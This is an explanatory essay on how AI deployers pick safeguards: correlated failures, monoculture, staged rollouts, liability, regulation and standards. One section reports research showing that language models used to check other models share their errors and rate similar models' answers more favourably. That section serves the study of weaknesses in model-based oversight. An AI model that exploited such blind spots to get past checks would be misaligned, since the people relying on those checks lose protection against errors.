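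Most real groups are in between. If only a tenth of each deployer's risk came from the shared weakness, all 100 would fail together about once in 1,000 years. That is still about 13,000 times as likely as ten unrelated failures in the same year.

Each deployer's failure can also do more harm when others fail at the same time. When one hospital's computers stop working, ambulances can take patients to another hospital, but this doesn't help if that hospital's computers have stopped too.

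### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that protects computers from attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how, on 19 July 2024, the company released a routine update to the Windows version to collect data on possible new methods of attack. The update crashed computers and left them restarting repeatedly. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that this affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. These included machines at hospitals and airlines, whose services were badly disrupted, so the share of devices that fail is a poor measure of the damage.

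The cause was an ordinary software error, a mismatch in the number of inputs. CRN's *CrowdStrike* reports that the company's own tests had missed it. Each customer had bought Falcon to make its computers safer, and for most of them it probably did. An AI vendor that updates a model for all its customers at once exposes them to the same kind of failure.

Using a mixture of operating systems limited the outage's effects. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file, so organizations that also had these systems could keep some computers working. The company soon corrected the file, but it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the Windows installations to come back online, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike also concluded that it should release such updates in stages.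 If a vendor sends an update to five of its 100 customers and waits a day before sending it to the rest, a fault like this one would stop only those five organizations.

### Programs written independently

Engineers have long tried to prevent common-cause failures in software by having separate teams each write their own version of the same program. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. The design's safety depends on the programs rarely being wrong at the same time.

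John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million more, comparing the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

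Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together, while unrelated failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The same mistakes appeared at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults that others shared. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make the same mistakes there without any contact.

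Even so, a second program helped a great deal. The counts in the paper imply that an average program failed on about 702 of the million tests, while both programs in an average pair failed together on only about 13, a reduction by a factor of about 54. If the failures had been unrelated, the factor would have been over 1,900. An engineer who relied on the larger figure would have been badly overconfident, but one who left out the second program would have lost most of the available protection.

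The experiment covered one fairly small program, and most of its programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. Testing cannot easily settle the argument for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can show that extremely rare failures are independent. A deployer that claims two safeguards never fail together has the same difficulty proving it.

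Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that interest in the method has revived because AI has made programs cheap to write. A company could now have ten versions written in an afternoon. But if one language model writes all ten, they may share more faults than the students' programs did.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Some deployers use a second language model to check the first. This protects them only if the second model detects errors that the first one makes.

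*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In another set, of 349 models, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may be harmless, because if the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right one and be counted as sharing an error.

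Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that allows for agreement by chance. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of those from one of Meta's Llama models. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

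Gorbett and colleagues found that using a checking model from a different developer does less than expected to prevent shared errors. They tested 15 models with downloadable weights from five families, asking pairs of models whether statements were true and reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. In one version of the test, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent, and in another version it was slightly higher. The correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depend on how often each model is wrong. A deployer should therefore test a checking model on the errors it is supposed to catch, even if it comes from a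 different developer.

Adding more models also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges. If every pair of judges has the same correlation *r*, then *N* judges are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so a correlation of about 0.44 would make nine judges equivalent to two.

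Deployers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge opposite statements separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs. Both models accept the false statement in ten pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The six contradictions prove that the models share errors in at least 6 per cent of the pairs. The test misses the other four shared errors, because a model that consistently gets a pair backwards never contradicts itself. Finding no shared contradictions is therefore only weak evidence that two models fail independently.

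### When everyone uses the same ranking

Shared software can also lower the quality of decisions even when it works normally. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same candidates. One firm, chosen at random, hires first, and the other hires the best remaining candidate on its own list. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a single vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms would get the same one.

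Firms that share a ranking can make worse hires. Suppose two firms hire one candidate each from a pool of three, of whom two are good and one is unsuitable. Any evaluator ranks the unsuitable candidate first 10 per cent of the time and second 20 per cent of the time, and puts the good ones in random order. If both firms use the same ranking, they hire its top two, so the unsuitable candidate gets a job 30 per cent of the time. If each firm makes its own ranking, this happens 28 per cent of the time, because the second firm's ranking sometimes corrects an error in the first's.

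A shared algorithm must therefore be somewhat more accurate than the firms' own staff for the firms together to hire as well as they would without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can do better by adopting an algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither adopted it. They do not show that this is common, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm improves hiring even when every firm uses it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

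The totals can hide harm to individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had unrelated preferences, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has less chance of getting an interview elsewhere. The same could happen to borrowers if most lenders bought the same credit model. It is less of a concern in hospitals that treat separate groups of patients, where the main danger is that the same fault appears everywhere.

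### Why uniform practice makes learning harder

To find out whether a safeguard works, researchers need some deployers that use it less than others. Suppose they compare hospitals that audit different shares of their AI-assisted scans and estimate how many missed haemorrhages each extra percentage point of auditing prevents. The uncertainty in the estimate is roughly

standard error = *σ* / (*s*√*N*),

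where *N* is the number of hospitals, *s* is the standard deviation of the share they audit, and *σ* is how much their results vary for other reasons.

With 100 hospitals, *s* at 10 percentage points and *σ* at 2 missed haemorrhages per 1,000 scans, the standard error is 0.02. If each extra point of auditing prevents 0.05 missed haemorrhages per 1,000 scans, the effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the researchers will probably detect it. If the hospitals become more alike and *s* falls to 5 points, the standard error doubles to 0.04, and the same effect is hard to distinguish from chance. Restoring the original precision would take 400 hospitals. If all the hospitals audit the same share, the researchers cannot estimate the effect, however many hospitals they include.

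A wide spread does not show what causes the relationship, however, since hospitals that audit more may also have better radiologists.

Widespread adoption can also look like stronger evidence than it is. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of research on how beliefs spread, describes people who guess in turn whether a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person draws three marbles in private and hears the earlier guesses. If the first three people say "red", the fourth should say "red" too, even after drawing two blue marbles and one red. Everyone after that does the same, so a hundred people can agree on the basis of two or three people's draws. If 100 banks have copied a review procedure from each other, a regulator should ask how many of them tested it before adopting it.

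### Communities that settle too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman proposed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, published in 2007, that sharing results quickly can sometimes make a group less likely to find the truth. His model describes doctors, or scientists, who choose between an old treatment and a new one:

1. The old treatment works half the time, and everyone knows this. The new one is slightly better, but nobody is sure whether it is better or worse.
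2. Each person starts with a random opinion and gives the treatment they prefer to a batch of patients.
3. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and update their opinions by the rules of probability.
4. The process repeats until everyone is almost certain that the new treatment is better, or until nobody uses it.

When every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch can lead everyone to abandon the new treatment at once. No further evidence about it arrives after that, so the mistake becomes permanent. Somebody is more likely to continue with the treatment long enough to discover that it works if each doctor hears from only two colleagues.

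Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of assumptions. Zollman had given the new treatment a success rate of 50.1 per cent. With ten people and batches of 1,000 patients, the advantage of limited contact fell below two percentage points when the success rate was 51 per cent, and vanished at 52.5. Limited contact also helped larger groups less. When 100 people all shared their results, 99.1 per cent of simulations reached the right answer, in about 20 rounds on average. With limited contact, every simulation reached it, but took 1,977 rounds on average. In medicine, that delay could cause far more deaths than the occasional wrong answer.

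Zollman now agrees that diversity helps only with difficult problems. Deployers may well face such a problem, since serious harms are rare and two sensible safeguards may differ only slightly. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows how closely these simple models match real communities. They also suggest better remedies than restricting communication, such as requiring more data before anyone abandons an option. Hiding results would be especially bad for AI safeguards, because a deployer that learned of a dangerous flaw would not tell the others.

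The best-known historical example of harm from too much communication is also in doubt. According to the usual account, a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, which found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, led doctors to abandon the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely dropped the idea. They add that other examples may be hard to find.

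A better-supported part of Zollman's argument is that too few hospitals will try new safeguards unless someone organizes it. A hospital that tries an unproven safeguard takes the risk itself, while every other hospital can use the result, so each would rather let another go first. How hospitals copy each other also matters. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted any better solution they came across could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one available, partly because the members did not all settle on the same solution so soon.

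### Planned variation

Deployers can keep differences that are useful for learning without tolerating every existing difference. The simplest way is to introduce a new safeguard in stages. Suppose 40 hospitals agree to audit more of their AI-assisted scans, and are randomly assigned in groups of ten to start in January, April, July or October. If missed haemorrhages fall at all 40 hospitals from January onwards, something other than the audits is probably responsible. If they fall in each group only when its audits begin, the audits are the likely cause. A staged start also showed that England's catheter programme had added little.

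A staged introduction also limits common-cause failures, since a harmful change affects only the first group if the harm is noticed before the others adopt it. The gap between groups must be long enough for the harm to become visible. A day would have been plenty for the CrowdStrike update, but a threshold that slightly raises the number of missed emergencies might need months.

Once every hospital has started, the comparison ends. If a question is still open, hospitals can assign two acceptable options at random and continue the comparison for as long as necessary. An even split is much more informative than a few exceptions. By the standard error formula, 40 hospitals split evenly between alert thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent give the same precision as about 210 hospitals of which only one in 20 uses the higher threshold.

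Such a trial is justified only if nobody has good reason to think that one option is worse for the people involved. It would be wrong to leave ten hospitals without anyone to answer their alerts just to make a comparison. The organizers also need to decide beforehand what result would end the trial, because patients at half of the hospitals may be getting the worse option.

### When sharing a safeguard is better

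Variety also has drawbacks, because it can include poor practice. Many American hospitals do not test most of their models, and little about their practice is worth preserving. If 50 deployers have safeguards that fail in 1 per cent of years and another 50 have safeguards that fail in 3 per cent, an average of two will fail each year. If all 100 adopt the better safeguards, the average falls to one, though more of the remaining failures may happen together.

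When organizations share a tool, a fault that one of them finds can also be fixed for all of them. If each deployer has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a fault in any week, a deployer with its own tool would take 100 weeks on average to find it. If 100 deployers share the tool and the vendor repairs it for everyone after the first report, the average falls to about 1.6 weeks. A hundred separate tools, each with such a fault, would be faulty for a total of 10,000 deployer-weeks on average, compared with about 160 for the shared tool. But this benefit depends on deployers reporting what they find and on the fault doing its damage slowly, unlike the CrowdStrike fault, which crashed millions of computers before anyone had time to report it.

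A rough rule puts these considerations together. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a deployer fails if each has its own safeguards, *q* the chance that a shared safeguard fails for everyone, and *m* the number of times more harm each failure does when all the deployers fail at once. Sharing reduces the expected harm if

*mq* < *p*.

If separate safeguards fail in 1 per cent of years and the shared one in 0.2 per cent, sharing is better unless a simultaneous failure is more than five times as harmful per deployer. For software that drafts letters, *m* is probably close to 1, but it could be much higher for a system that all the emergency departments in a city use to decide who needs treatment first. The rule leaves out learning, which matters most when nobody has good estimates of *p* and *q*, as is usual in AI oversight.

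| Practice | Same or different? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making sure alerts reach someone who can act | Same everywhere | The benefit is clear, and variation would teach nothing useful |
| Share of outputs that people audit | Different, by plan | Nobody knows the best share |
| Software updates | Same in the end, but at different times | A fault can stop with the first group |
| A model that checks another model | Different from the model it checks, if about as accurate | A copy is likely to repeat the original's mistakes |
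| What staff do when the system stops | Independent of the main supplier | A backup from the same supplier may stop at the same moment |

The last row addresses a weakness that APRA found at some large Australian financial firms.

Regulators can also set a common standard for results and leave the method open. For example, a regulator might require reviewers at every deployer to catch at least 95 per cent of planted errors. One bank might meet this standard with two independent reviewers, and another with a single reviewer who has more time. Both banks' customers would have the same minimum protection, and a flaw in one method would not affect everyone.

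## What pushes deployers toward common practice

Lawyers, regulators, insurers, software suppliers and competitors all influence which safeguards deployers choose. Deployers seldom choose by comparing the evidence for each safeguard, and these influences can lead them to adopt similar practices whether or not those practices prevent harm.

### How organizations come to resemble each other

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell describe three ways that organizations come to share practices, none of which requires evidence that the practices work. Coercion comes from bodies that an organization depends on, such as a regulator that can fine it. Imitation happens under uncertainty, as when a bank that can't tell which review procedure is best copies a bank that seems successful. Professional norms spread because people with the same training take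 the same ideas from one employer to the next.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt some structures mainly to look legitimate, and that when a structure gets in the way of daily work, they keep it on paper and let staff carry on as before. Their essay was theoretical, but the surgical teams are a good example, since their records showed twice as many completed checklist items as the video did.

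### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Radio forecasts had warned of strengthening winds. The tugs' masters had their own radios, but neither worked, and the owner had supplied none. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios.

The owner was liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote in his 1932 opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*, that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". American courts have cited the case ever since for the rule that following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it.

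Hand also pointed out that there was no custom here, since some tugs had radios and others did not. He thought that in such a case a court could call the first group right and the second too slack. This would be a bad general rule, because a court could also have called hospitals right for adopting tight blood-sugar control, which would have led to more patient deaths.

The decision about the tugs was sound because the court had evidence that a radio would have changed what the masters did. Four other tows had taken shelter that day, and masters who testified had received the morning forecast or something like it. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* said he would have taken shelter if he had heard it. Radios were also cheap and fairly reliable. A patient who sues a hospital over an untested sepsis model would need similar evidence that a test would have led the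 hospital to change the model's threshold or stop using it.

The barges had a different fault. The court found that the inspections of their pumps had been "perfunctory" and thought that proper ones would have prevented the loss.

### Medicine's exception, and what courts may ask of AI users

Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, explains that for most of the twentieth century, American courts let the medical profession set its own legal standard through its customs. Courts did not give tug owners this privilege, but judges doubted that juries could assess medical practice and trusted doctors to put patients first.

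Judging doctors by custom protected outdated care and made improvements risky. University doctors often told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" with a discredited treatment than to abandon it. Custom was also hard to prove, because expert witnesses rarely knew what share of doctors would have done what the defendant did.

Many states have since adopted a standard based on what a reasonable doctor would do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, adopted a standard based on what other clinicians regard as competent care. Juries can reject a customary practice that falls short of that standard. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

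Courts that overrule custom can also make mistakes. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. About one person in 25,000 in that age group had the disease. If the test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of healthy people, it would produce about 250 false alarms for every real case.

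The law on AI is still forming. The law firm Wilk Auslander, in *AI and the Law Series overview*, finds that American courts have consistently held the deploying organization responsible. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on harm from AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the *Bolam* test still applies to clinicians who use AI. Under that test, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the doctor's actions. According to another firm, DAC Beachcroft, the statement adds that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when their peers would have used it. This gives professionals a legal reason to follow their peers' practice.

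Hurwitz and Lu surveyed a fairly small sample of reported American technology cases in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026). Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and violating one was rarely enough to lose the case. They expect courts to treat AI standards with the same caution, because custom is valuable when it reflects long experience and AI customs are too new to reflect it.

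Liability favours effective safeguards only when someone can show what a safeguard would have changed and victims know they have a claim. Hurwitz and Lu note that breaking one's own safety policy can count as evidence of negligence. So a cautious lawyer might advise a deployer to promise less in writing, even if its staff do the same work.

### What the law requires in Europe and Colorado

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the EU's AI Act will require of organizations that deploy high-risk systems. They must appoint competent overseers, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make certain decisions about them. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must suspend its use. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that public bodies, and banks that use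 AI to assess borrowers, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

The amendment that postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest also weakened a duty already in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

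Colorado has retreated further. Its 2024 law would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to the law firm Proskauer. The state postponed that law and then repealed it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The replacement covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters. As the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes it, deployers must:

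- notify people that they use such a tool;
- explain its role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone;
- let that person correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision;
- keep records for at least three years.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Draft rules from October 2026 came with a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that this promise is not binding and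 that the state has not estimated compliance costs. Consumer groups including EPIC want stronger rules.

Neither Article 26 nor Colorado's law, as summarized, requires deployers to test a system's accuracy on their own cases, though such testing is the best supported of the main safeguards. Both require human review, which helps only in some conditions. Legislators may prefer human review because it gives people someone to appeal to, which is valuable in itself. But the laws could make deployers' practices more alike without making their systems much safer.

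California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January, define human review more carefully. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only if a tool makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This should rule out two-second approvals, but a reviewer could meet all three conditions and still miss most errors. A business that wants to avoid the rules therefore has a reason to appoint such a reviewer, but no reason to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

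### Accreditation and certificates

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality checks, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training. The two bodies said detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

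The guidance could influence hospitals because they already prepare for the Joint Commission's visits, but so far it is only advice. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, by Joyce, Silcox and Economou-Zavlanos, finds no widely adopted standards for AI safety in practice and warns of a divide between hospitals with and without the resources to oversee AI. A voluntary certificate could widen that divide, since the first to apply will probably be hospitals that already test their systems.

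ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI that any kind of organization can adopt. An outside auditor can certify that an organization meets it. Hurwitz and Lu compare it to a quality system rather than a technical safety standard. A certified hospital should have a procedure for choosing and reviewing an alert threshold, but the certificate doesn't show that the threshold suits the hospital's patients.

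Certificates of this kind can accompany real improvements in safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces certified to a similar standard for occupational safety. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but injuries and illnesses also fell by about 20 per cent after it. However, employers usually find out when a worker is hurt, which helps them tell whether their procedures are failing, while many AI deployers would first have to start looking for harm.

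### Insurers and default settings

Insurers have more reason than most to care whether a safeguard works, because they pay when it fails. Many cyber insurers made multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, a condition of cover. But such a condition can also lead applicants to give false answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication for remote access, but Travelers said the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

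AI insurance is less developed. Since January 2026, many American insurers can use standard policy wording from Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A deployer without this cover has more reason to be careful, but the exclusion does not specify which precautions to take. Insurers that exclude this harm also have no claims to learn from.

A vendor can change practice much faster than an insurer or a legislature, because customers get a new default without having to choose it. Defaults can spread worse safeguards as easily as better ones. When Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, the check was a better safeguard than human approval, judging by the company's trial.

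The EU AI Act will give vendors' instructions more weight. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of those instructions, and lets them decide how to organize the human oversight that the vendor specifies. A hospital that keeps to a recommended threshold may therefore feel legally safe, even if the threshold is wrong for its patients. The duty to suspend a dangerous system partly addresses this problem, but a hospital that has never tested the system may have no reason to suspect a danger.

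### Signs of imitation and empty compliance

There is little direct evidence that AI deployers copy each other. The Australian lender that planned more AI for fear of being "left behind" was imitating its competitors' adoption of AI, not their safeguards. Nobody seems to have traced how a particular safeguard spread from one deployer to another.

There is more evidence that deployers adopt safeguards in name without doing the work they require. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to prove human oversight point to an organization chart. They often can't name the reviewer, say what would make that person intervene, or produce a record of an intervention. This is one person's experience, but an inspector could ask for the same three things.

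Survey results also fit Meyer and Rowan's argument. Health systems have adopted AI governance structures much faster than hospitals have adopted accuracy testing. But the figures come from different surveys and years, and a hospital may reasonably set up a committee before it starts testing.

US agencies' 2025 compliance plans may be another example. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy, the General Services Administration and Veterans Affairs each described its obstacles to using AI in nearly the same words it had used the year before. The obstacles may not have changed, or the agencies may not have reassessed them.

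### Four designs for a standard

Whoever writes a standard can choose how much room to leave for justified differences.

| Design | Justified differences | Main weakness | Small deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Not allowed | A mistake in the rule affects everyone | Easy to understand, but possibly expensive to follow |
| Minimum floor | Allowed above the floor | Deployers may do the minimum and stop | Affordable if the list is short |
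| Scaled to risk | Allowed where the risk differs | Deployers may understate their risk | Cheap for low-risk uses, but classifying a use takes skill |
| Comply or explain | Allowed for any stated reason | Stock explanations that nobody reads | Following the default is cheap, but justifying a departure may not be |

A rule requiring every hospital to set its deterioration alert at 5 per cent would force Southfield to ignore its shortage of nurses at night. Minimum requirements suit safeguards that should have no exceptions, such as making sure someone receives the alert.

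The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* is scaled to risk. It has a simpler version for organizations at an early stage, and advises those with riskier uses to start with the areas that matter most. In its example, a chatbot that answers simple questions while staff are watching becomes riskier if it runs all night, unsupervised, and takes harder questions. The guidance allows for differences in risk, but not for deployers that face the same risk and prefer different trade-offs.

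Comply-or-explain rules allow for differences between organizations. The approach became prominent in British company law after the Cadbury Report of 1992, which led the stock exchange to require listed companies to follow a code of good governance or publish their reasons for departing from it. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) covers 245 companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over that period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. A 2009 study for the European Commission found inadequate explanations for over 60 per cent of departures.

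Yet some departures were well founded. In *One size does not fit all, after all* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed the rest, including those that complied fully. This may be because better-run companies write better explanations, and profit is a poor measure of safety. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every departure as a fault.

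Explanations improve only if someone reads them and can act on them. Shareholders can sell their shares or vote against directors, but hospital patients will not study a notice about alert thresholds. The US federal rules for high-impact AI include a form of comply or explain, since agencies must publicly explain their waivers. Of the 20 plans that FedScoop examined in 2025, 17 addressed waivers, but none reported approving one.

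A regulator could also specify what an explanation must contain. Southfield would have to state its reason and the number of extra patients missed, and also what it does to protect those patients and when it will review the decision. If the explanation were published, hospitals with similar staffing could check whether the same reason applies to them.

Small deployers spread the cost over fewer decisions. Suppose a yearly local test costs $20,000. A hospital that makes 300 AI-assisted decisions a day would pay about 18 cents per decision, while a clinic that makes 20 a day would pay $2.74. Exempting small organizations, as California does for businesses below certain limits on revenue and data, saves them the money but leaves their patients or customers with less protection. Colorado's law has no exemption for size. The EU offers smaller firms simpler paperwork and lower penalties, though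 White & Case notes that many of the requirements remain.

Sharing the work would reduce the cost without lowering the standard. If fifteen such clinics split the cost of one test, they would spend as little per decision as the hospital. The test would need enough cases from each clinic to show whether the system performs badly at any one of them.
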